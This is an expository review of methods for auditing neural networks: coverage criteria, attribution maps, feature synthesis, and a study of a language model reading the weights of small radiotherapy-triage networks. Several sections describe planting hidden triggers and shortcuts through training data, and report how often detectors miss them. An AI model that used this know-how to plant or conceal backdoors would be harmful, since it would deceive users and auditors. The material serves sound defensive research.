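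Another of their results better supports the basic idea. In a digit classifier with 268 units, an average image activated about 84. Two images of the same digit shared an average of 74.2 active units, while two images of different digits shared 45.9. Newly activated units are therefore a sign of a new kind of input, though not necessarily of a new kind of error.

Sun and colleagues used linear programming to generate tests for small digit classifiers. On four of these networks, they reached at least 98% sign-sign coverage, and between 7% and 19% of the test pairs contained an adversarial example. However, they had the solver find the smallest change that met each coverage goal, which favours pairs close enough to count as adversarial. These numbers don't show how many adversarial examples a similar search without coverage goals would have found.

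One of the two claims Xie and colleagues make for path coverage is that it rises as a test set includes more errors. They took 1,000 test images and replaced between 1% and 10% of them with misclassified or adversarial images. Path coverage rose more consistently than the other criteria as the share of errors grew. They rescaled the changes in each criterion to a common range, so the graphs don't show how large the increases were.

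The other claim is that path coverage correlates with output impartiality, which is highest when the classifier's answers are spread evenly over the labels. With 500 images per test set, the correlation averaged 0.871 across four classifiers, while neuron coverage had zero correlation with impartiality at every threshold. With 100 images, path coverage's average correlation was 0.612, but for one classifier it was −0.055.

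Part of this correlation follows from how path coverage is defined. A test can only reach bins that belong to the label the classifier gives it, so if a ten-class classifier gives every test the same label, path coverage can't exceed 10%. A tester who wants evenly spread labels can count them with only black-box access.

### The evidence against

The earliest objection was that neuron coverage is too easy to achieve. Sekhon (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, cites experiments by Sun, Huang and Kroening in which 25 random inputs covered nearly 100% of the units. In Sekhon's own tests of LeNet-1, a small digit classifier, two inputs reached 100% coverage at an activation threshold of 0. The search then went on to find many failures that a developer who stopped testing at full coverage would have missed.

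Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) ran a much larger study, *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, using more than 6,100 hours of computing on graphics processors. They trained 25 image classifiers, attacked each with three methods, and retrained it on the results of each attack, for a total of 100 networks. They checked whether coverage and robustness ranked the networks in a similar order. One of their robustness measures, the CLEVER score, estimates the smallest change to an input that flips the label. Its rank correlation with neuron coverage was between −0.16 and −0.29. A correlation of −0.2 means that, in 60% of pairs of networks, the one with higher coverage has the lower robustness score.

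This negative correlation is weak evidence against coverage as a way to judge tests, because all networks trained on the same dataset received the same test set. The result shows that a network is not more robust because a given test set activates more of it, but few software engineers would expect a program to be better because its tests run more of its lines. In the more relevant retraining results, Dong and colleagues found no link between how much the added images raised coverage and how much retraining improved robustness, except a negative one for top-k coverage on CIFAR-10. But they added only images produced by attacks, so they didn't compare images chosen to raise coverage with similar images that left it unchanged.

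Yang and colleagues made that comparison using DeepHunter, a tool that rotates, blurs, brightens and otherwise alters images. They kept the altered images that the classifier got wrong, retrained classifiers either on those that raised coverage or on those that did not, and compared the results on 11 measures of quality. None of the differences was statistically significant (p-values between 0.079 and 0.487). This is the most direct test of whether coverage identifies better examples, and it found no sign of a benefit, although a larger study might still find a small one.

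Their study mainly replicated work by Yan and colleagues and confirmed that gradient attacks cause more misclassifications than coverage-guided generation (p < 0.001). Defenders of coverage-guided generation can reply that the methods find different failures, because a gradient attack adjusts pixel values and can't rotate or blur a picture. That is a good reason to test with rotated and blurred images, but a tester can do this without measuring coverage.

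Two other critical papers reached similar conclusions. According to Xie and colleagues, *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) found that the criteria could not distinguish between test sets of equal size with different shares of misclassified natural images. Xie and colleagues' own results are less negative. K-multisection coverage and neuron coverage at threshold 0.5 did rise as they added natural errors, but did not always rise when they added adversarial images. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) added a coverage goal to a gradient attack. According to Yang and colleagues, this made the attack worse at finding adversarial examples. DeepXplore also found fewer disagreements when its coverage goal was on.

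### Finer criteria

Xie and colleagues accept much of this criticism, but respond that the older criteria count activity without showing how it relates to the decision, and that better criteria could avoid the problem. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, compared many of the finer criteria, though not path coverage. They built some test sets of handwritten digits with images from more and more classes, others with up to 10% adversarial images, and others with up to 10% images containing a hidden trigger. The trigger was a white square in one corner, and they had trained the classifier to label any image containing it as a 7.

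| Criterion | More classes | More adversarial images | More trigger images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | flat | flat | flat |
| Neuron coverage, thresholds 0.2 and 0.75 | rises | flat | flat |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.5 | rises | rises | falls |
| k-multisection, k = 10 and 1,000 | rises | rises | rises |
| Boundary and strong activation | rises | rises | rises |
| Top-k, k = 10 | rises | rises | falls |
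| Sign-sign | flat | rises | flat |
| Sign-value | flat | rises | falls |
| Value-sign | rises | rises | falls |
| Value-value | rises | flat | flat |

The table omits top-k coverage with k = 1,000 because the reported values can't be right. Raising k can't lower this measure, but the reported value for LeNet-1 on the standard test set falls from 88.57% at k = 10 to 1% at k = 1,000.

The k-multisection and boundary criteria did best, and the four criteria adapted from avionics did not respond reliably. Sign-sign coverage was 0% for every set in the first and third columns, probably because two natural images rarely differ in the state of only one unit or group of units. Sun and colleagues got nearly full coverage by constructing suitable pairs with a solver, but an ordinary test set contains few such pairs.

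Even the best results don't show that these criteria can find a hidden trigger. Coverage rose after the researchers added images containing the trigger, but an auditor who suspects a trigger has no such images. If the images are correctly labelled, accuracy also reveals the problem. It fell from 98.5% to 89.6% as the share of trigger images rose to 10%. Coverage could be more useful for unlabelled images. In the set with 100 trigger images, about 65 images pushed the same unit outside its training range, compared with at most one in the clean set. A cluster like that would be worth investigating, but unusual images can be harmless or meaningless, and random noise may also push units out of range.

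### Why there is no pass mark

Coverage numbers are too sensitive to technical choices for an auditor to set a workable minimum, such as 90%, as the avionics standard does for flight software. Pei and colleagues reported that the standard 10,000 test digits covered 57.7% of LeNet-1 at a threshold of 0.75. Usman and colleagues reported 23.8% for the same design, images and threshold. The teams trained their networks separately and may have counted or scaled the units differently.

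*Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) measured how coverage varies across ten networks with 5 to 54 layers. At a threshold of 0.3, the CIFAR-10 test images covered more than 99.9% of the units in both a 21-layer and a 54-layer ResNet. At 0.9, the same images covered 43% of the units in the smaller network and 20% in the larger one. The test set can therefore seem complete or badly inadequate depending on the threshold, and nobody has a principled way to set it.

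Coverage is currently more useful for finding gaps in a test set than for grading it. Usman and colleagues' tool displays how often the tests activate each unit. If a unit is never active, the developer can look for inputs that activate it, or consider removing the unit if none exist. Once every unit has been active, the measure can't reveal any more gaps, but many errors can remain, as the toy network shows.

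All these experiments used older designs, mainly convolutional networks, and extending the criteria to Transformers requires further choices. A Transformer applies the same units to every word or image patch, so a tester has to decide whether activating a unit at one position is enough to count it as covered. Attention weights are always positive, so a single input would cover all of them at threshold 0.

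## Do explanations help people find what is wrong with a classifier?

A coverage tool can show that no test activates a certain unit, but a developer still has to work out what the unit responds to and whether that matters. For image classifiers, two kinds of tools produce pictures that can help. An attribution map colours the pixels of an existing image by how much each contributed to the label. Feature synthesis generates a new image that strongly activates a chosen unit or label. With both, a person has to interpret the picture to diagnose the problem, so researchers have tested people as well as the tools.

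### Two kinds of picture

The simplest map shows the gradient of the label's score for each pixel. If the toy network's two inputs were pixels, the map at (0.6, 0.2) would contain +1 and −1. Other common methods are:

- Gradient × input, which DeepCheck used to rank pixels, gives +0.6 and −0.2 here.
- Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image, often a black one, to the actual image, and multiplies the result by the difference between the two.
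- SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image.
- Guided backpropagation passes the gradient back through the network but replaces negative values with zero at every ReLU unit.
- Grad-CAM uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer, where units still correspond to areas of the image, so it colours regions instead of single pixels.
- Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the score falls.
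- LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's answers on altered copies of the image.

Occlusion and LIME need only black-box access. Software can also draw SHAP scores as a map. The methods don't always agree. With (0, 0) as the baseline, integrated gradients splits the toy network's total of 0.4 into +0.6 and −0.2, while SHAP gave +0.5 and −0.1.

Someone debugging a classifier with a heatmap hopes that a fault will make the map highlight the wrong part of the image. If the classifier recognises wolves by the snow behind them, for example, the map should highlight the snow.

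Feature synthesis starts from random noise or an ordinary photograph and follows the gradient of a chosen unit or label, as some test generators do. On the toy network, the strongest input for label A is (1, 0), with a score of 1.1, and the strongest for label B is (1, 1), with a score of −1.9. A developer who assumed that the network simply compares its two inputs would expect (0, 1) for B, but the network labels (0, 1) as A. The synthesised input shows, without any data, that B depends on the sum of the inputs. On an image classifier, the equivalent would be a synthesised "wolf" that is mostly snow.

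### Maps that hardly depend on the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether maps reflect what a network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and compared the maps before and after. They used Inception v3, a large photograph classifier, and small networks for digits and clothing. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its map should look completely different. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but guided backpropagation, and a version of Grad-CAM combined with it, produced almost the same map however many layers the researchers randomized.

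They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until accuracy on the training images exceeded 95%. Such a network has memorised the training images and can only guess the labels of new ones. Guided backpropagation still coloured most of the digit, as it would for a working classifier.

With integrated gradients and gradient × input, the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original signs almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of a bird remained visible in the map. The map keeps the shape of the image because multiplying by the input gives black pixels a score of zero, as in DeepCheck's ranking. Even an edge detector, which uses no classifier, produces similar pictures. So the fact that a map looks sensible is poor evidence that it describes the model.

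Passing the check is not strong evidence either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contain several objects, only one of which determines the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object, and both produced maps visibly different from those of a random network, so the check gave no reason to prefer either method. Most images in the original experiments showed one main object, which almost any map would highlight. Researchers still use the check on newer designs. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, randomising the weights of a vision Transformer called HiT greatly changed its maps.

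These tests also assume that nobody is trying to deceive the viewer, but the party being audited can make attribution maps look innocent.

### What people do with the maps

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted several flaws and then asked people to judge the results. For one flaw, they put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest, and trained an eight-layer network to tell birds from dogs. The network then classified skies and forests with no animals in them with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds.

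The researchers compared 15 kinds of map with a mask that covered only the background, using a measure of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical pictures. Thirteen scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.1. All 15 scored at least 0.78 against a more lenient mask, which took into account how the map looked for the background alone. Most of the maps therefore reflected the shortcut, but they were much less useful for finding wrong labels in the training data. When the researchers mislabelled 10% of the training images, the map for a mislabelled image looked much the same as the map from a network trained with the correct label (similarity 0.73 to 0.99).

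In the user study, 54 people played the part of a quality tester at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs, the predicted breeds and one of three kinds of map, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median ratings were:

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted flaw | 4 | 4 | 3 |
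| Background shortcut | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Mislabelled training images | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants gave the lowest ratings to the model with mislabelled training images, but they mostly cited its wrong predictions rather than the maps. They also rejected a model with a randomised top layer because of the labels it predicted. The maps mattered more for the model with the background shortcut. Most participants noticed that the colour in the maps was not where they expected it, and the median rating fell by two points for two of the three methods, though some participants still recommended the model. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people can judge dog breeds for themselves and might rely more on maps in an unfamiliar task.

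A later study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), examined what happens when the user doesn't know which shortcut to look for. The researchers trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, and planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images of one class. To confirm that a network relied on the shortcut, they added it to images that the network had placed in other classes. They counted the network as faulty if more than 85% of these images switched to the class linked to the shortcut. They counted a network as sound only if fewer than 10% switched, for every shortcut and class.

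They then recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, and told only some of them about possible shortcuts. Besides SmoothGrad maps, the study tested two other kinds of explanation. TCAV measures how much a label depends on a concept, such as stripes, that the user defines with example images. Influence functions list the training images that most affected a prediction. The median ratings, on the same five-point scale, were:

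| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The researchers conclude that no explanation led uninformed people to reject the faulty model, and that only TCAV led informed people to reject it. All three explanations did lower the uninformed group's rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3. But the training images lowered the rating of the sound model just as much, so those images may only have made people more doubtful in general. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, people rated the faulty model one point below the sound one, but a rating of 3 does not show that they had identified what was wrong with it.

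The maps also raised false alarms, often colouring the hospital tag even when the network ignored it. On the dog photographs, the researchers compared four kinds of map with a mask of the tag alone. The similarity was 0.71 to 0.88 for the network that relied on the tag and 0.73 to 0.81 for the one that didn't. An auditor could not have told from a brightly coloured tag which network had produced the map.

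### Why it is easier to confirm a shortcut than to discover one

Someone who suspects the tag can test it directly by pasting it onto images that lack it and counting how many labels change. This test needs only black-box access, and its result is much easier to interpret than a map. Adebayo and colleagues used it to establish which of their networks were faulty. They advise people who do use maps to confirm a suspicion to choose images that contain the suspected feature and to compute the map for the label that the feature is thought to favour, both of which require a specific suspicion.

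If a developer doesn't already suspect a particular flaw, saliency maps may not reveal it. A map can only highlight what is in the image, and a rare feature may not be in any of the images the developer inspects. If one training image in 3,000 contains a certain sticker, someone who looks at the maps of 100 random training images has about a 3% chance of seeing it. If the sticker does appear, the map will probably highlight other things too, and the viewer has to realise that the sticker is the one that shouldn't matter.

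Some shortcuts are not confined to one part of an image. Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps they tested did not reliably reveal background blur, even when the researchers knew about it. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tests ResNet18 and a vision Transformer with three planted shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, the type of background, and a tint over the whole image. The tint represents differences between cameras or hospitals. It affects every pixel, so a map cannot single it out by highlighting a region.

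Even a map that highlights the right place doesn't show what the classifier is responding to there. If a map colours the knee joint, the classifier may be measuring the gap between the bones, or it may be responding to the scanner's contrast setting. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) similarly point out that a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, not which pixels were active.

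Researchers disagree somewhat about how general the negative result is. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes scoring types of explanation on how well they detect unknown shortcuts, and according to its subtitle, some "may be effective". The two positions are compatible because an explanation can contain information about a shortcut that a suitable calculation detects but a human viewer misses.

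Several tools try to list a classifier's possible flaws instead of relying on a person to notice them. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trace a prediction to particular regions of particular training images and report that this exposes patch shortcuts that conventional attribution misses. The approach makes sense for discovering shortcuts because the training images must contain the shortcut, even if the image being examined doesn't.

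*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) automates more of the work. Its method maps how concepts inside a vision Transformer, ViT-B/16, influence one another, then looks for concepts that the model relies on for a class but that rarely occur with that class in a set of images. Without human annotation, it found suspicious links for the classes "freight car" and "hummingbird". However, the images must not share the model's bias. If every wolf in the set stands in snow, the method would not flag snow, because it always occurs with wolves.

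*Testing DNN Image Classifiers for Confusion & Bias Errors* (Tian, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) presents DeepInspect, an earlier tool that produces warnings instead of pictures. DeepInspect records how often each unit is on for each predicted label. If two labels have very similar records, it warns that the classifier may confuse them. It also compares distances between labels to look for bias. In one classifier, "baby" was much closer to "woman" than to "man", and the classifier often labelled a man with a baby as a woman. On average, 72.6% of the confusion warnings and 66.8% of the bias warnings were correct. A developer can check each warning by counting errors on labelled images, but the tool doesn't explain what in the images causes the errors.

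### Generating the trigger instead of waiting for it

Feature synthesis should have an advantage when the data has no examples of the flaw. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 12 hidden triggers in a ResNet50 that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Four triggers were stickers, such as a smiley face that made the network label an image "bullfrog". Four were visual styles, such as a jaguar-skin texture over the whole image. The other four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which made the network label a photograph "cicada". The stickers and styles worked on 82 to 100% of test images, and the objects on 31 to 43%. Accuracy on clean images fell by only 2.9 percentage points, which an ordinary accuracy test could easily miss.

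The researchers first tested 16 attribution methods under favourable conditions, using images that already contained a sticker. They measured how well each method's map matched the sticker's true position, with an edge detector as the baseline. Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods did somewhat better than the baseline on average, and the remaining ten did not.

They then tested nine synthesis methods, two of them new. Each method produced 100 images for each trigger, and the researchers kept the ten that best achieved the method's objective. For each method, they showed these images to 100 people, who had to pick the true trigger from eight options. Another 100 people saw the results of all nine methods together, for a total of 1,000 participants. Random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time.

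No single method helped people find the right trigger more than half of the time. Two of the best methods use an image generator to create patches that fool the classifier wherever they appear in a picture. People did best overall when they saw all the methods together, but not by a statistically significant margin. None of the methods worked for the style triggers. Synthesising images for the label itself worked better than synthesising them for ten hidden units strongly linked to it, which suggests that the network represents a trigger by a pattern across many units. Replacing the human participants with CLIP, a model that matches images and text, gave worse results.

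An auditor would face a harder task than the participants, who chose from a list that always contained the answer and used tools that the researchers had aimed at the right label. An auditor who suspects a trigger in an unfamiliar model would have to examine up to 1,000 labels and describe what they see without any options. Some triggers work only on one type of image, such as a green star that makes the network label a wallet "orangutan", and the tools started from images of the right type. Casper and colleagues add that networks tend to learn planted triggers very strongly, so real flaws may be harder to find. They also acknowledge that the results may depend on the 12 triggers and the survey's design.

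However, feature synthesis has an important advantage over maps because its output can be tested. One of the new methods, SNAFUE, first generates a patch that fools the classifier, then searches 265,457 natural images for ones that the network represents in a similar way. It pastes these images into other photographs and keeps the pasted images that change the label. On a ResNet18 without planted triggers, it found that pictures of cats could make the network label an envelope a "carton", and that pictures of young children could make it label a tandem bicycle a "tricycle". Anyone can re-run these tests, and a person can usually describe what the successful patches have in common.

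The success rate depends on the labels. For pairs of classes that the network already tended to confuse, 19.5% of the best natural patches worked on at least half of the images. When the researchers tried to make the network mistake clothing for traffic objects, only one patch in 1,000 worked that often. They chose this combination because a car that mistakes a pedestrian's clothes for a street sign could be dangerous. The low rate is mildly reassuring, but it may also reflect the limits of the search.

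### What an attribution leaves open about nearby inputs

Even when a person has identified the right feature, its attribution may not show how changing it would affect the classifier's score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), proves this for a group of methods that includes SHAP and integrated gradients. With these methods, a person cannot safely conclude from a high positive attribution that increasing the feature will raise the score, or from an attribution of zero that the feature doesn't matter.

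A network with one input x is enough to show the problem. With a single feature, these methods give it the whole difference between the score at the input and the score at the background. Let the input be 0.6 and the background 0:

| Score | At x = 0 | At x = 0.6 | Attribution | Effect of raising x slightly from 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) | 0 | 0.6 | +0.6 | Score rises |
| 3·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.3) | 0 | 0.6 | +0.6 | Score falls |
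| 2·ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.3) | 0 | 0.6 | +0.6 | No change |
| 0.6 − 2·ReLU(x) + 4·ReLU(x − 0.3) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | Score rises |

The first three networks have the same attribution, but each behaves differently near the input. The last has an attribution of zero even though its score is sensitive to x. The attribution depends on the network's behavior over the whole range from 0 to 0.6, so you can't infer the slope at 0.6 from it.

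The theorem generalises this example under four conditions. The method must be complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the score and the average score on the background. It must also be linear, meaning that if the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each attribution depends only on that feature's function. The background must include values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any local behaviour of interest with straight-line pieces elsewhere, as ReLU networks of reasonable size can.

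Suppose a user has a rule for deciding from the attribution whether the score rises or falls near the input. Take the rule's lowest chance of being right over all models whose score rises, and its lowest chance over all models whose score falls. The theorem proves that these two chances add up to at most 1, which is the total for a coin toss, since it is right half the time in both cases.

This result concerns guarantees, so it doesn't imply that SHAP is useless on every real network. Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They tested whether each method could tell if increasing a feature would raise the output more than decreasing it, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME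 were sometimes much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. The image result is weaker evidence about debugging, because the researchers treated each pixel as a separate feature, whereas a person reading an attribution map looks at whole regions.

*InstaSHAP* (2025) argues that the theorem's tests are the wrong ones for SHAP, because they concern a whole neighbourhood and a single SHAP value describes a single point. The tests become easy if the user computes how the SHAP value changes as the feature changes. In the table above, this would mean calculating the attribution at 0.5 and 0.7 as well as at 0.6, which does separate the first three networks. The argument is correct, but it also means that the usual output, one score per feature, isn't enough for these tests. *InstaSHAP* considers SHAP's poor handling of interactions between features a more serious limitation.

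Another reply is that the result applies only to rich classes of models. Attribution recovers the behaviour of a linear model exactly, but a linear model hardly needs explaining. *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023), a blog post, makes this point by comparing attribution to clustering algorithms, whose guarantees required assumptions so strong that the clusters would have been obvious anyway. Attribution can fail even on slightly more complicated models. For a family of simple curves too restricted for the main theorem to apply, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the sign of the attribution disagrees with the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) reports unsatisfactory scores for classifiers with only true-or-false inputs and for smooth regression models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different limit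 for simple functions with one group of correlated features, and shows that scoring the group as a whole avoids it.

Correlated features also cause problems when a developer retrains a model. If two features carry nearly the same information, equally accurate models can rely on either one. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, in that case, no feature ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across the models and complete. An auditor who examines one fixed model can give up stability, but the ranking may change when the model is next updated.

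*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting the choices behind an attribution, such as the baseline and how the method alters inputs. This would let an auditor reproduce a score, but not use it to answer a question about nearby inputs.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly. If the score can't change faster than a known rate, random queries near the input will detect a sensitive feature with a probability the user can calculate. Suppose the score changes by at most one unit per unit of input, and the user wants a 90% chance of detecting a change of 0.01 within a range of 0.05. By their formula, testing one feature takes about five queries, while testing ten together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, takes roughly 20,000. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features, so someone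 still has to decide which pixels of a photograph to test.

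## Can an auditor read a flaw directly from the weights of a small network?

A network with eight named inputs is much easier to inspect than one that reads thousands of pixels. If its owner has also written down the rule it should follow, an auditor could in principle check the weights against that rule without running the network. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) planted flaws in small networks and tested whether Claude Opus 5.5, a general-purpose language model made by Anthropic, could find and repair them this way. Researchers at MIT had just reported that another language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could read and edit the weights of small networks. They called this weight-space programming.

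### Four rules for a radiotherapy request

Before a hospital irradiates a tumour in the head or neck, its staff write a planning request with dose goals for the target area and nearby organs. Software can plan many of these requests automatically, but some set goals that no plan can meet. The networks in the study read eight numbers from each request and decided whether to send it to automated planning or escalate it to a physicist. Under the written protocol, a request needs escalation if at least one of four rules applies, and not otherwise:

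- Cap rule: the dose that must reach 95% of the target is higher than the maximum allowed anywhere in the target.
- Jaw rule: more than 0.1 cubic centimetres (cc) of jawbone must receive the target dose, and that dose exceeds the jaw's limit.
- Cord rule: the limit for the spinal cord is lower than the lowest dose achievable for this patient.
- Missing-structure rule: the request sets a goal for a structure that is absent from the patient's plan data.

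The jaw rule is the only one with two conditions. Suppose the target has a volume of 150 cc and includes 15 cc of jawbone. At most 5% of the target, or 7.5 cc, may receive less than the target dose, so at least 7.5 cc of jawbone must receive the target dose or more. If the target dose is 66.5 gray (Gy, the unit of radiation dose) and the jaw's limit is 53.1 Gy, no plan can meet both the target's dose requirement and the jaw's limit.

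The main networks had two hidden layers of 16 ReLU units and 433 parameters. A score above zero meant "escalate".

### Planting flaws through the training data

The researchers created the flaws by changing the training data. To hide the jaw rule, they made sure that every training request that broke it also broke the cap rule. A network can then label all these requests correctly without using the jaw, and it will pass any test drawn from the same data. The networks learned this shortcut and missed every request in which only the jaw rule applied. The researchers hid each of the other three rules behind a partner in the same way.

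The training labels for another group of networks followed an outdated cord rule, which escalated a request only when the limit was more than 3 Gy too low. A further group learned a hidden trigger. Its training labels were "plan" instead of "escalate" when a structure was missing and the target volume was between 212 and 216 cc. The main test had 21 networks, with three for each of these six flaws and three healthy ones. The healthy networks made between zero and three errors on about 417,000 test requests.

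Claude received the protocol, the input ranges and the weights to four decimal places. It had no data, could not run code, and did not know which flaws the researchers had planted. It had to decide whether the network followed the protocol for every allowed request, describe any requests where the network did not, and give the smallest set of weight changes that would correct the network. Disagreements within 0.3 Gy or 0.3 cc of a threshold did not count. If Claude had not finished after 45 minutes or two replies of maximum length, the researchers asked for an immediate answer and recorded it as a forced verdict.

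They then ran the network on requests that matched each claim. A flaw counted as detected only if the confirmed claims covered at least half of the failures it caused.

| Planted flaw | Wrong decisions among affected requests | Networks in which Claude found it | Parameters changed in each successful repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap rule ignored | 98–100% | 3 of 3 | 3, 3, 39 |
| Jaw rule ignored | 100% | 3 of 3 | 21, 24, 53 |
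| Cord rule ignored | 99.9–100% | 3 of 3 | 5, 4, 3 |
| Missing-structure rule partly ignored | 54–68% | 3 of 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Cord threshold shifted by 3 Gy | 99.9–100% | 3 of 3 | 3, 1, 2 |
| Hidden trigger | 58–96% | 1 of 3 | 1 |

Claude found the flaw in 16 of the 18 flawed networks, including all 15 with an ignored rule or a shifted threshold. The 95% confidence interval for the overall rate is 67% to 97%, but it applies only to networks trained by these recipes. The 18 networks form six groups of three, and those within a group differ only in their random starting point, so the study covers six distinct flaws.

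To check whether Claude could have guessed the answers from the protocol, the researchers also gave it the same instructions three times without the weights. Each time, it named the jaw rule as the most likely problem but predicted that the network would escalate too many requests, whereas the planted flaw made it escalate too few. With the weights, Claude correctly identified the ignored rule in all nine networks that ignored the cap, cord or missing-structure rule. Guessing the same rule for all nine would have been right for at most three.

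### Working out a shifted threshold by hand

The cord rule depends on the deficit d, the lowest achievable cord dose minus the requested limit. The network receives each dose as (Gy − 50)/10. Suppose a unit in the first layer has a weight w on the achievable dose, the opposite weight −w on the limit, a bias b, and no weight on anything else. Its sum is

w · (achievable − 50)/10 − w · (limit − 50)/10 + b = w · d/10 + b

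If w is positive, the unit switches on when d rises above −10b/w. With w = 2 and b = −0.52, for example, it switches on above a deficit of 2.6 Gy. A request with an achievable dose of 47 Gy and a limit of 45 Gy has a deficit of 2 Gy, so it is impossible and needs escalation. But the unit's sum is 0.4 − 0.52 = −0.12, so it stays off and cannot push the score towards "escalate".

In the three networks with the shifted threshold, the earliest unit of this kind switched on at a deficit of 2.5 to 2.7 Gy. In every other network that had such a unit, the earliest one switched on at 0.03 Gy or less. The shifted networks' values are slightly below the planted 3 Gy, probably because the unit's output has to grow before it can raise the score above zero.

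Claude's answers include the same calculation and give a shift of about 3 Gy in all three networks. In the example, raising b by 0.6 corrects the flaw by moving the switch-on point down by 10 × 0.6/2 = 3 Gy. Claude's three repairs worked the same way, changing only the biases of one to three units.

### Flaws that show up in single units

Reading the weights was less impressive than the detection rate suggests, because simple formulas found the same flaws. If a network ignores a rule, the first-layer weights on that rule's inputs tend to be small. Nusrat and Nusrat measured the overall size of the weights leaving each input, averaged it over each rule's inputs, and picked the rule with the smallest average. This formula identified the ignored rule in all 20 networks with this flaw, including eight from outside the main test. It missed all three shifted thresholds, which the switch-on formula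 found. Neither formula found a trigger.

However, the researchers chose both formulas knowing which flaws they had planted. Claude did not know the flaws and still picked a suitable calculation for each network. An auditor who doesn't know what is wrong needs to be able to do the same, because a formula that suits one flaw can fail completely on another.

Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, tested ways to detect triggers from the weights of Transformers with about 2,000 parameters. Their best hand-made statistic ranked a network with a trigger above a clean one 93% of the time for the type of trigger it suited, but only 45% of the time for a fainter version of the same trigger, which is below the 50% expected by chance. They also trained a language model to answer questions about weights, using networks with harmless faults and no triggers. It scored between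 74% and 89% on four types of trigger.

But the trained reader raised many false alarms. At a setting that caught 94% of the standard triggers, it also flagged 20% of the clean networks. If one network in 100 had a trigger, only about one in 22 flagged networks would have one.

Networks that play simple games provide more evidence that language models mostly pick up what is visible in the first layer. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, showed GPT-6 Astra the weights of networks that take a 10 × 10 game board as input and choose a move. Each first-layer weight belongs to a known square and a known kind of object, so anyone can plot the weights as a map of where things happen on the board. From the weights of a network trained to play Whac-A-Mole, Astra recovered the nine holes and named the game in all three attempts. But it incorrectly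 described the player as collecting a mole by stepping on it. The player has to stand on the mole and choose the "do nothing" action, which the researchers had assigned to whacking. This kind of error matters because an auditor would need to know what the network does in a given situation.

### Faster ways to find the same flaws

In the clinical study, Claude also audited some networks without seeing their weights. It received the protocol and could test up to 150 requests of its own design in three batches. These audits took two to three minutes per network, whereas reading the weights took from several minutes to more than half an hour. The researchers tried one network for each ignored rule and one with the shifted threshold, and Claude found the flaw in all five. It also judged one healthy network correctly and found one of the three triggers, but not in the network where it had found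 the trigger by reading weights. Its description of the trigger in this audit covered a range of volumes 4.5 times too wide, and counted as correct only because the researchers had sampled the trigger's range so densely.

An even simpler test needed no language model. The researchers wrote the protocol as a short program, ran all 21 networks on 399,528 requests, and counted disagreements:

| Networks | Errors per network |
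|---|---|
| Ignored rule or shifted threshold | 10,523 to 76,876 |
| Hidden trigger | 354 to 473 |
| Healthy | 0 to 3 |

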